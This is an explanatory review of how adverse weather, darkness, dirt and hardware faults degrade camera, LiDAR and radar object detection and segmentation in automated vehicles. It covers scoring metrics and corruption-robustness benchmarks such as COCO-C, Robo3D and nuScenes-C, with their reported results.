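# How weather, darkness and sensor faults degrade object detection and segmentation in automated driving

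## How driving perception works and what weather, darkness and dirt do to its sensors

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without input from a human driver for at least part of a trip. To do so, it must keep track of where the road goes, what else is on it and how fast everything moves. Perception is the part of the system that does this. It consists of sensors, mostly cameras, LiDAR (a laser scanner) and radar, and of models, which are programs that have learned from many examples labelled by people. Fog, rain, snow, darkness and dirt degrade the data that the models receive from the sensors.

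In *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021) report that precipitation falls 11 percent of the time on average worldwide. They also report that the University of Michigan took its self-driving Mcity shuttle out of service whenever rain or snow kept the windscreen wipers running continuously.

### The three tasks and where their output goes

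A 2D detector takes a camera image and draws a rectangle around each object, with a class (car, pedestrian, bicycle) and a confidence value. The rectangle has no depth. Semantic segmentation gives a class to every pixel of an image, or to every point of a laser scan, so it also covers things that can't be counted as separate objects, such as road, pavement and vegetation. 3D detection places a box around each object in space, with a position, a size and a heading. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, also requires a speed for each box and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing.

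A tracker links the detector's boxes from one moment to the next and works out where each object is heading. A planner uses these tracks to choose a path that avoids a collision, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Segmentation contributes a map of where the vehicle can drive. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) reviews some newer systems that divide the space around the car into small cells and estimate which ones are occupied. These systems count a tyre rolling across the road as an obstacle even if no detector has learned the class "rolling tyre".

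If a detector misses a pedestrian in a single frame, the tracker fills the gap. Longer gaps are more dangerous, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. Caesar and colleagues therefore added a measure of the longest interruption in each track, arguing that many short breaks may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds. False detections matter too, because a false box in the lane can make a car brake unnecessarily.

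### How researchers score a model

Most scores start from intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by a predicted and a true region divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a true object of the same class exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

Suppose an image contains ten cars and a detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct. Its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75 percent, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. Lowering the confidence a box needs to count raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off over all confidence thresholds as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP averages AP over the classes. Some benchmarks use an IoU threshold of 0.5 alone, while others average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95,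 so that a box around the right car with imprecise edges also lowers the score.

The usual score for segmentation is mean IoU (mIoU), the average of the IoU over all classes. The IoU for the class "pedestrian" is the number of pixels with that label in both the model's output and the true labelling, divided by the number with that label in at least one of them. Averaging over classes gives pedestrians the same weight as the road, even though they fill far fewer pixels.

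In 3D, IoU works badly for small objects. Shift a box around a 4.5-metre car forward by half a metre and the IoU is still 0.8. Shift a box around a pedestrian half a metre wide sideways by the same distance and it drops to zero. Caesar and colleagues therefore match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and average AP over these thresholds and over ten classes. The protocol is still in use, for instance in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) then combines this mAP with five average errors:

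$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,e_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_5$ are the errors in position (metres), size (1 minus IoU once the boxes are aligned), heading (radians), speed (metres per second) and attributes (the share that is wrong). Any error of 1 or more scores zero. Two detectors from 2019 had almost the same mAP, 30.4 percent for MonoDIS, which uses only camera images, and 30.5 percent for PointPillars, which uses only LiDAR. But MonoDIS had larger position errors and an average speed error of 1.55 m/s, compared with 0.32 m/s for PointPillars, so its NDS was lower, at 38.4 percent compared with 45.3 percent.

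To measure robustness, researchers change the test data and score the model again. A corruption is a change to sensor data, such as noise, blur or added fog, that leaves the true content of the scene the same, and its severity level is its strength. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, defined two summary numbers that much later work has adopted. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages the score $P_{c,s}$ over all $N_c$ corruption types and $N_s$ severity levels. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides the result by the score on clean data:

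$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{N_c N_s}\sum_{c}\sum_{s} P_{c,s} \qquad\qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

mPC and rPC can rank the same detectors in opposite order. Suppose a hypothetical detector A scores 40 on clean data and 20 under corruption, while detector B scores 60 and 24. B has the higher mPC and is the better detector in bad conditions, but A has the higher rPC, 50 percent against 40, because it loses a smaller share of its clean score. On these scores, B is the better choice for a carmaker. A researcher who wants to know which design resists corruption would look at A, but with some care, since a detector that scores only 5 on both clean and corrupted data has an rPC of 100 percent. Michaelis and colleagues rank models by mPC and ask for the clean score, mPC and rPC.

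Neither mPC nor AP measures danger. mPC weights every corruption equally, however rarely it occurs on the road, and missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead lowers AP no more than missing one far off on the pavement.

### Cameras

A camera lens focuses light onto a chip with millions of tiny receivers. Each produces an electric charge proportional to the number of photons, or particles of light, that hit it. The receivers register only brightness, so each is covered by a red, green or blue filter. A processor then estimates the two missing colours of each pixel from its neighbours, reduces noise and corrects lens distortions. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists what can go wrong in each part of this chain.

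Fog lowers contrast because its droplets scatter light from a distant car out of the line of sight and scatter daylight into it, making the car and its background closer to the same grey. Falling snow hides parts of objects and blurs their edges, and snow on the ground covers lane markings. Much of the harm from rain happens at the lens, where a single drop can distort or block a large part of the view.

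Darkness makes images noisier relative to the signal because photons arrive at random. A receiver that collects $N$ photons on average will vary by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next. That variation is 1 percent of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10 percent at 100, which may be more than the difference in brightness between a dark coat and a dark hedge behind it. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Glare from a low sun or headlights drives receivers to their maximum, and no shapes can be distinguished within a patch of pixels that are all at maximum.

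### LiDAR

A LiDAR sends out short pulses of infrared laser light and times their return. An echo from 50 metres away arrives after about a third of a microsecond. The sensor sweeps many beams across the scene to build a cloud of 3D points. The 32-beam unit on the nuScenes cars delivers up to 1.4 million points a second. Because a LiDAR emits its own light, it works as well at night as in daylight, although Zhang and colleagues note that an extremely strong light source can leave a large black area around itself in the data.

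Weather affects the pulse in two ways. Droplets and flakes remove light from the beam on the way out and back, at a rate per metre called the attenuation coefficient. Distant and dark objects then return too little light to register, which shortens the usable range. The droplets also send some light straight back, which is called backscatter, and the sensor records points in mid-air where there is no object. Snow that other cars whirl up can have both effects at once. In Finnish and Swedish tests that Zhang and colleagues describe, it left empty regions in the point cloud ahead of and behind the test car.

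Dirt acts on the sensor's window. In one experiment they cite, an even layer of dust cut a scanner's maximum range by 75 percent.

### Radar, and why fog does not stop it

Automotive radar sends out radio waves, usually at 77 to 81 GHz. In the common design, the frequency of the outgoing wave rises steadily. The farther away an object is, the more the outgoing frequency has risen by the time the echo returns, so the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. Repeating this many times within a tenth of a second gives the object's speed towards or away from the sensor, which neither a camera nor an ordinary LiDAR measures in a single shot. A row of antennas gives the direction, because an echo from the left reaches the left antenna slightly earlier.

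These radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, more than 4,000 times longer than the 905-nanometre light of a typical LiDAR. How strongly a droplet scatters a wave depends on its size compared with the wavelength. A wave passes a much smaller object almost undisturbed, as a long sea swell passes a thin post. Fog droplets measure some thousandths to hundredths of a millimetre, which is far smaller than the radar wavelength but larger than that of the light, so the many droplets in fog scatter the light much more strongly. In the fog model that Srivastav and Mandal use, with a visibility of 50 metres, about 2 percent of the laser light is left after 50 metres of one-way travel, while the radar signal hardly weakens.

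Raindrops are millimetres across, close to the radar wavelength, and there are far fewer of them in a cubic metre of air than there are droplets in fog. Srivastav and Mandal call radar immune to adverse weather, but they calculate that it loses somewhat more signal than LiDAR in rain, though neither loses much over 200 metres. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) also uses models and finds that radar loses more signal than LiDAR in rain but less in fog. Zhang and colleagues give losses of about 10 decibels per kilometre for 77 GHz radar in heavy rain and about 35 for LiDAR, but their LiDAR figure is for visibility below 500 metres, not for a rain rate, so it does not contradict the other results. At 10 decibels per kilometre, the signal loses a bit over a third of its power on the round trip to an object 100 metres away, which a radar can usually tolerate.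 Srivastav and Mandal consider false returns from raindrops a bigger problem than signal loss, more so for LiDAR than for radar, where most such returns are nearly stationary and seldom mistaken for a moving object.

Radar produces a less sharp picture than LiDAR or a camera. The smallest angle a sensor can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna or lens. A 4-millimetre wavelength and a 20-centimetre antenna give about one degree, and a car has little room for a wider antenna. Srivastav and Mandal list 1 degree for the newest automotive radars, 1.5 to 4 degrees horizontally for older ones and 0.1 to 0.2 degrees for LiDAR. *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021) gives about 0.02 degrees for an ordinary camera. At 100 metres, one degree spans 1.7 metres, 0.2 degrees spans 35 centimetres and 0.02 degrees spans under 4 centimetres.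 A pedestrian beside a parked van can therefore merge with it into a single radar echo, unless the two differ enough in distance or speed. Smooth surfaces also reflect radio waves like mirrors and produce ghost objects.

Zhang and colleagues graded the effect of each condition on each sensor from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false or failed detection). Grade 3 means perception errors occur up to 30 percent of the time, and grade 4 means they occur 30 to 50 percent of the time.

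| Condition | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain (under 4 mm/h) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Heavy rain (over 25 mm/h) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fog (visibility under 500 m) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Dense smoke or mist (visibility under 100 m) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Snow | 2 falling, 3 lying | 5 | 2 |
| Strong light | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt on the sensor | 5 | 3 | 2 |

These grades are a survey's judgements, not measurements from one experiment, and "30 percent" can also mean 30 percent of the pixels or laser points. The broad pattern is believable, but a difference of one grade between two cells probably means little. The last row is still important because dirt is the only condition here that both reaches grade 2 or more on all three sensors and may go unnoticed by a driver inside the car.

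### Three causes of failure

When a detector misses a pedestrian in bad weather, the cause may be that the information never reached the sensor because fog blocked the light or mud covered the lens. For *MUSES*, a dataset of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues asked annotators to label every pixel of a camera image and mark those whose class they could not make out. The annotators then received laser data, neighbouring frames and a clear-weather recording of the same place, which let them fill in some of the gaps. Where they could identify a region only with this help, the image itself lacked the necessary information. Training on such images cannot restore it, although a model can guess from context, as people do.

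In other cases the information reaches the sensor, but in a form unlike anything in the training data. Michaelis and colleagues show an example in which a standard detector no longer finds an object once they add snow to the image, although a person still sees the object plainly. This difference between the training data and what a model meets later is called domain shift. Training can help here, at least in principle. Whether a person can still see the object is therefore a rough test for telling the two causes apart, though it is less useful for point clouds, which people read poorly. Real fog usually involves both causes, because it removes detail from distant objects and makes near ones look unfamiliar.

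Sensor hardware can also fail. Pixels die, lenses crack, a laser diode loses power, a knock turns the camera by half a degree, or no image arrives. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts such events by origin and separates hardware, calibration and software faults from environmental effects such as glare, fog and dirt, because different safety standards apply to them. Another category covers combinations, such as when a small crack lets moisture into a lens and the condensation scatters light. A broken sensor needs diagnosis and repair, and training a detector on foggy images does not prepare it for this kind of fault.

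Researchers study these failures in several ways. They artificially corrupt stored images and point clouds to measure how much a given model's performance drops when one thing changes and the rest of the scene stays the same. Physical simulation relates that drop to a quantity measurable outdoors, such as visibility in metres. Tests with fog chambers, sprayed rain and deliberately dirtied lenses show what a real sensor outputs when real water or mud is in the way. Recordings from ordinary drives show how models perform when weather, wet roads and other people's driving all change together. Experiments with remedies measure how much performance can be recovered through training, adaptation or an additional sensor. Only vehicles on public roads can show whether poor perception ends in a collision, and their developers need to know this before they decide in which weather and light a car may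 drive itself.

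## Tests with artificially corrupted camera images

The easiest way to measure how snow or noise affects a detector is to add it digitally to photographs that people have already labelled. The labels still apply, and any drop in the score must come from the corruption because nothing else has changed. Comparing photographs from a clear day and a snowy day doesn't isolate the effect of the snow, since the traffic and the light differ as well.

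### The Robust Detection Benchmark

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich set the pattern for such tests in image classification, where a model only has to name what a picture shows. In 2019 Michaelis and colleagues adapted their corruptions to object detection as the Robust Detection Benchmark. It has 15 corruptions in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (which imitates the random arrival of photons) and impulse noise (single pixels with extreme values).
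- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic transform, which warps the image.

Each corruption comes at five severity levels, which makes 75 altered copies of every test image. Michaelis and colleagues applied the corruptions to PASCAL VOC and COCO, which hold everyday photographs, and to Cityscapes, which holds street scenes, to create PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. COCO-C has 375,000 images, made from 5,000 originals.

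Developers are not allowed to train on any of the benchmark's 15 corruptions. They cannot foresee every disturbance on the road, so the benchmark is meant to measure how a detector copes with one it was not trained on. Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of corruption did not help a model with others. A detector trained on the benchmark's snow could therefore score well and still fail in snow that looks different. The researchers supply four other corruptions for tuning during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation.

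They mainly tested Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time. Its backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, was the 50-layer ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Clean score | Score under corruption (mPC) | Share kept (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

The PASCAL scores use a single IoU threshold of 0.5, while the COCO and Cityscapes scores average over 0.5 and stricter thresholds, so part of the gap between PASCAL and the other two may come from the scoring. COCO and Cityscapes share a scale, and the detector scores almost the same on clean images from both. Corruption reduces that score by half on COCO and by two thirds on Cityscapes.

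Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes, which makes sense because a blur a few pixels wide barely affects a car that fills half the image but can erase a pedestrian 20 pixels tall. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size more directly by pixelating COCO images and sorting the results by object size. Detectors kept more of their score on objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels than on those of at most 32 by 32. They also coped very well with images that contained a single object, but their losses began to grow once there were more than three and levelled off at around ten. Overlap between objects made hardly any difference, which Pathak and colleagues found counterintuitive. A busy street combines both disadvantages because it has many objects, and a lot of them are small.

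Small objects in driving images are often distant. Some of the loss on Cityscapes therefore comes from road users that a slow car would have time to detect later, when they fill more of the image. A car on a motorway has to detect them while they are still far away, because it needs that distance to brake.

### Why better detectors seem more robust

Michaelis and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN on COCO with larger backbones. The largest raised the score from 36.3 to 41.3 on clean images and from 18.2 to 23.4 on corrupted ones, so corruption still lowered the score by about 18 points. Hybrid Task Cascade, the strongest detector they tested, combined a large backbone with a better head (the part of the network that turns features into boxes) and extra training data. It scored 50.6 on clean images and 32.7 on corrupted ones, again a loss of about 18 points.

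Hybrid Task Cascade kept 64.7 percent of its clean-image score on corrupted images (its rPC), compared with 50.2 percent for the ResNet-50 detector. Both lost the same number of points, and Hybrid Task Cascade's rPC is higher only because it started from a higher score. This gives little reason to think that it resists corruption in a new way.

Improving only the detector's head helped less. Cascade R-CNN, which has a more elaborate head but the same ResNet-50 backbone, scored 4.1 points higher than the basic detector on clean images and only 1.9 points higher on corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a head can't extract information that the backbone has already lost. They found a larger gain from adding copies of the training images repainted in the style of artworks.

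They also checked whether corruptions that change an image more do more harm. On PASCAL, they found a weak correlation (0.45) in the opposite direction: the detector tended to keep more of its score under corruptions that changed the pixel values more. Fog and brightness shift almost every pixel but leave edges and local patterns in place, while impulse noise changes only a few pixels but does drastic damage. The amount of pixel change therefore predicts the effect on a detector poorly.

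### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer designs have since replaced all of the detectors scored in 2019. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), Becker, Weiss and colleagues tested three recent members of the YOLO family, which are built for speed (YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO11), and RT-DETR, a detector based on a transformer. A transformer network relates every part of an image to every other part, while the older convolutional networks build up features from small neighbourhoods. Becker and colleagues applied the 15 benchmark corruptions, the four tuning corruptions, 24 distortions from research on image quality and 16 simulated camera and system faults to COCO.

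All four detectors lose accuracy as severity rises, following similar trends. At the same nominal level, the benchmark corruptions generally reduced YOLOv10's accuracy more than the image-quality distortions did. Becker and colleagues attribute this to purpose, since Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the benchmark corruptions to stress a model, while the image-quality distortions are meant to span differences that people notice. That is probably right, but four of the 24 image-quality distortions show no change to the image at any level on any of the study's three measures. If those four did nothing, they make the whole group look milder than it is. The simulated faults, such as a damaged memory chip or a bad cable, produced abrupt failures unlike any of the usual corruptions.

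Detection performance still depends heavily on the type of corruption. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) reports that YOLO models trained on COCO did best under brightness changes and mild blur, which fits what Michaelis and colleagues found about brightness in 2019.

A detector that misses objects in a bad image may return few boxes or none, and an empty result looks the same as an empty road. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), Becker's group measured how well a detector's own confidence can reveal that an image is corrupted, using a score where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation of clean and corrupted images. The best confidence signal scored 78 at severity 5 and 53 at severity 1. A small extra network, trained to recognize degraded images from the detector's internal features, scored 97 and 89 at the same severities. The network was less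 reliable on photographs of real bad weather, and it does not show whether the detector has made a mistake on an image it flags.

Some newer detectors are open-vocabulary: they detect whatever a text prompt names instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) tested such detectors, including Grounding DINO, on COCO-C. Although these detectors are trained on very large collections of images and captions, their scores without adaptation came close to zero at high severity for Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and pixelation.

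Pathak and colleagues compared six families of open-vocabulary detectors. They pixelated each image by dividing its width and height by $2^s$, where $s$ is the severity, and then enlarging it again. At severity 3, an object keeps about as much detail as it would at eight times the distance. Few other corruptions have a severity this easy to interpret. The table shows the COCO scores of some of the detectors.

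| Detector | Clean | Pixelated | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE-Pro | 61.7 | 51.8 | 84% |
| MM-Grounding-DINO-L | 53.0 | 37.6 | 71% |
| GLIP-L | 51.2 | 34.2 | 67% |
| GLIP-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% |
| GLEE-Lite | 53.7 | 26.9 | 50% |
| YOLO-World-L | 45.4 | 10.1 | 22% |

The number of points lost varies between models. GLEE-Pro loses 10 and YOLO-World-L loses 35, although their clean scores are only 16 points apart. GLEE-Lite and GLEE-Pro share a design and a training procedure and differ mainly in the backbone, with GLEE-Lite using a convolutional network and GLEE-Pro a large transformer. Across model families, Pathak and colleagues found that detectors with similar backbones kept similar shares of their clean scores, whatever else differed between them. Robustness correlated weakly to moderately with the amount of training data (0.35 to 0.42 on COCO) and more strongly with model size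 (0.68 to 0.78). The text prompt did little to make up for a degraded image.

This agrees with the 2019 finding that robustness depends mostly on the backbone. The most robust detectors are also large, which is inconvenient for carmakers because a car has to run its detector many times a second with limited computing power.

The choice of test images can also make a detector look robust. Pathak and colleagues ran the same detectors on ODinW-13, a set of 13 smaller datasets. Under strong pixelation, the detectors kept about 60 percent of their score, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. About half of the ODinW-13 images contain a single object, and only about 10 percent of the objects are very small, compared with about 42 percent in COCO. The higher figure is therefore little evidence of how robust a detector would be on a city street.

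### Semantic segmentation

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Respect to Common Corruptions* (Kamann and Rother, 2020) was the first large study of this kind for segmentation. It used almost 400,000 images made from Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, a dataset of varied everyday scenes. The study tested models trained only on clean images. Most were versions of DeepLabv3+, then among the best segmentation models. Kamann and Rother gave it different backbones and removed or replaced its components one at a time to see which affect robustness.

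Atrous convolution, a filter that samples pixels spaced some distance apart and so covers a wider area, helped against many corruptions. So did a link that carries features from an early stage of the network directly to a late one. The Dense Prediction Cell, a component its designers had optimized for clean images, made the results on corrupted images considerably worse. Anyone who chooses a segmentation model only by its score on clean images could therefore pick the wrong one for bad weather.

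Kamann and Rother report that the models generalized well to noise and blur but not to digital and weather corruptions. Noise can still degrade results. In one of their examples, shot noise covers half of a street scene and defocus blur the other half, and the version of DeepLabv3+ that performs best on clean images gives a clearly worse output than a version with a component removed. Many networks handled a realistic simulation of camera lens blur well, so the blur filters in the standard benchmarks may be harsher than the blur from any working lens.

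Five years later, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covered 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors. Scores have risen steadily on clean images but more slowly on corrupted ones. In segmentation, models with transformer backbones did significantly better under corruption than those with convolutional backbones. InternImage was one of the best models on corrupted images but still lost a significant part of its score. DeepLabV3, a predecessor of the model that Kamann and Rother studied, did poorly.

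This benchmark ranks models by their worst result over all corruptions at a given severity level, whereas Michaelis and colleagues use the average. A model that scores 60 under 14 corruptions and 5 under a fifteenth has an average of about 56 but a worst result of 5. The worst result is more informative for a safety engineer, provided that the corruption behind it can occur on the road. The benchmark's findings were the same with averages.

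Model size also affects robustness in segmentation. *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers* (2024) tested three families of transformers on corrupted versions of Cityscapes and ADE20K and notes that robustness tends to drop significantly in the compact models, which are the easiest to run on a car's onboard hardware.

Several groups now start from a large encoder pretrained on a huge and varied collection of images. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) describes the winning entry in a competition where models trained only on Cityscapes were tested on unfamiliar image conditions and objects. The winners added a very simple decoder, which assigns the classes, to the pretrained encoder DINOv2 and trained the whole model on Cityscapes. They proposed no new method for robustness. *Segment-Anything Models Achieve Zero-shot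 Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) compares the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose model that outlines objects, with convolutional and transformer-based segmentation models on corrupted Cityscapes images. It argues that the Segment Anything Model is robust without any training on driving data.

These results fit the pattern in detection, where the backbone matters most, but they are harder to interpret. Models must not be trained on the test corruptions, which is easy to check when the training data is a few thousand street scenes. An encoder trained on an enormous collection of images has probably already seen many blurred, noisy and foggy pictures. That is an advantage for a carmaker, but it means a good score no longer proves that the model can handle a disturbance that is new to it.

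### How strong is severity level 3?

A severity level is a setting in a program. Becker and colleagues measured how much each level changes an image, using three standard measures of image difference. One, PSNR, compares pixel values and is given in decibels, with a lower number meaning a bigger change. Another, LPIPS, compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images, and a higher number means a bigger change.

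| Corruption | PSNR, level 1 | PSNR, level 5 | LPIPS, level 1 | LPIPS, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 10.6 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 | 20.7 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 11.8 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 24.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Better benchmark results in fog than in blur do not prove that a detector handles fog better, because the fog may have been weaker. Which corruption is stronger depends on the measure. By PSNR, the lightest fog changes an image more than the heaviest defocus blur, with the typical pixel off by about 20 percent of the full brightness range in fog and 9 percent in blur. By LPIPS, even the heaviest fog changes the image less than the heaviest blur.

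A higher severity level does not always corrupt the image more. For colour saturation, level 3 is milder than level 2 on all three measures. The same level can also have different effects in different programs. Becker and colleagues compared two programs that offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5. At level 1, one gives a PSNR of 27.5 and the other leaves the image unchanged. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same software.

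Unlike the other corruptions, elastic transform warps the image so that objects move. The labelled boxes stay where they were, so a detector that correctly finds a shifted car can lose points. Becker and colleagues advise caution with these scores, which make up one fifteenth of every mPC.

### What the average covers

mPC weights all 15 corruptions equally, so JPEG compression counts as much as fog. Four of the 15 belong to the weather group, which makes up 27 percent of the score, and one of those four is extra brightness. None of the 15 simulates rain or night, which drivers in most places meet far more often than frost on the lens. Shot noise imitates one effect of low light but does not darken the image. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* adds eight corruptions for detectors, including low light and a version of fog that takes depth into account.

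The standard filters do not account for depth. The fog filter treats a car 100 metres away the same as one at 10 metres, although real fog hides the distant car long before the near one. The filter therefore probably makes near objects too hard to detect and distant ones too easy. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examines whether segmentation scores on such images predict losses in real weather.

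The standard tests also apply one corruption at a time. On a wet night, drops on the lens, motion blur and noise degrade the image together, and adding up the separate losses does not give the combined loss. Researchers can apply several filters in sequence, but the order matters. Blur smooths away noise already in the image, while noise added afterwards stays sharp. In a real camera the blur comes first, because it arises in the lens or during the exposure, and much of the noise arises in the chip behind the lens.

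Nearly all these tests score single images, so they don't show for how long a detector loses sight of a pedestrian.

The benchmark produces a separate score for each corruption and severity level, so a carmaker could replace the equal weighting with weights based on how often each condition occurs where its cars drive. But weather stations record fog as visibility in metres, and fog at severity level 3 does not correspond to any specific visibility.

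## Tests with corrupted LiDAR data and failing cameras in 3D detection

A point cloud is a list of positions, each with an intensity (the strength of the returned light). Most image filters, such as JPEG compression, have no equivalent for this kind of data, so benchmarks for LiDAR delete, shift and add points in recorded scans. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) was, by its own account, a first attempt at such a benchmark for detectors. Larger benchmarks followed in 2023.

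### What goes wrong in a point cloud

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, imitate eight problems:

- Missing beams: dust and insects stick to the sensor and block some beams until someone cleans it. The program deletes all points from a quarter, half or three quarters of the beams.
- Crosstalk: the LiDAR picks up pulses from another car's LiDAR and records points at wrong distances. The program moves a small random share of the points a long way.
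- Incomplete echo: a black car reflects so little infrared light that it almost disappears from the scan. The program deletes 75, 85 or 95 percent of the points on vehicles and leaves the true boxes in place.
- Motion blur: the car moves while the LiDAR is still scanning. The program adds a random offset to the coordinates of the points.
- Wet ground: a film of water 0.2 to 1.2 millimetres deep weakens the echo from the road, and the weakest points vanish.
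- Fog and snow (two corruptions): echoes from objects weaken, and false points appear in mid-air.
- Cross-sensor: the program thins out the scan to resemble one from a LiDAR with fewer beams.

Random offsets are a crude imitation of motion blur. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 70 centimetres during one turn of a LiDAR that spins 20 times a second. This skews the scan, but neighbouring points shift together, so a flat wall stays thin, whereas random offsets turn it into a fuzzy layer.

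False points also affect scores differently in segmentation and detection. For segmentation, Kong and colleagues give points created by fog, snow and crosstalk a label that the scoring ignores. A model that labels a patch of fog "car" is therefore not penalized, while a detector that draws a box around the same patch produces a false alarm. This difference may partly explain why Kong and colleagues found segmentation models steadier than detectors in fog and snow.

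### The main benchmarks

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) covers cameras as well as LiDAR. Its 27 corruptions consist of four kinds of weather (snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight), ten sensor faults, three motion effects, eight changes to individual objects and two misalignments between the sensors. Three of the object changes are not corruptions in the strict sense, because they shear, scale or rotate the road users themselves.

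*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduces RoboBEV, a benchmark for models that merge images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. Its eight corruptions are brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, fewer colours, lost cameras and lost frames.

| Benchmark | Base datasets | Corrupted sensors | Corruptions | Severity levels |
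|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-C, nuScenes-C, Waymo-C | KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open | LiDAR and cameras | 27 (24 on KITTI) | 5 |
| Robo3D | KITTI, SemanticKITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open | LiDAR | 8 | 3 |
| RoboBEV | nuScenes | Cameras | 8 | 3 |

Robo3D also contains a "KITTI-C" and a "nuScenes-C", and the RoboBEV images are a third "nuScenes-C". Below, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C refer to the versions by Dong and colleagues.

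### LiDAR detectors

The table gives mAP on nuScenes-C in percent. The average covers all corruptions that apply to the detector's sensor, at all five levels.

| Detector | Sensor | Clean | Snow | Fog | Moving object | Average | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 59.3 | 55.9 | 43.8 | 44.3 | 49.8 | 84% |
| SSN | LiDAR | 46.7 | 46.4 | 41.6 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 87% |
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 27.7 | 27.6 | 24.5 | 19.4 | 23.4 | 85% |
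| BEVFormer | Cameras | 41.7 | 5.7 | 32.8 | 20.2 | 22.8 | 55% |
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.7 | 5.1 | 27.9 | 16.6 | 18.6 | 54% |
| FCOS3D | Cameras | 23.9 | 2.0 | 13.5 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 43% |

The most harmful corruption for the LiDAR detectors is an error in motion compensation, the step that uses the car's position and heading to undo the skew in a scan. When Dong and colleagues add small random errors to that position and heading, CenterPoint drops from 59.3 to 11.0. Such a failure would come from the car's localization, not from a fault in the LiDAR.

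When the LiDAR loses part of its field of view, CenterPoint's score falls to 20.8, and all three LiDAR detectors keep between 32 and 35 percent of their clean scores. The detectors are very different, so the similarity of these shares suggests that the result mostly reflects how much of the surroundings the LiDAR still covers. A better detector wouldn't help much, because it would receive no points from objects outside the remaining field of view.

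Thinning out the whole scan, by contrast, costs CenterPoint less than one point, and crosstalk costs it under three.

Weather lowers scores far more on KITTI-C than on nuScenes-C. In simulated snow, PointPillars drops from 78.4 to 36.5 on KITTI-C (for cars of moderate difficulty) but loses almost nothing on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues think that detectors trained on nuScenes cope better because the dataset contains bad weather, such as rain. That is plausible for rain but less convincing for snow. The scoring may also contribute. KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for a car, while the loosest nuScenes threshold accepts a box whose centre is up to 4 metres off. A box that snow has shifted slightly can therefore fail on KITTI and still count on nuScenes.

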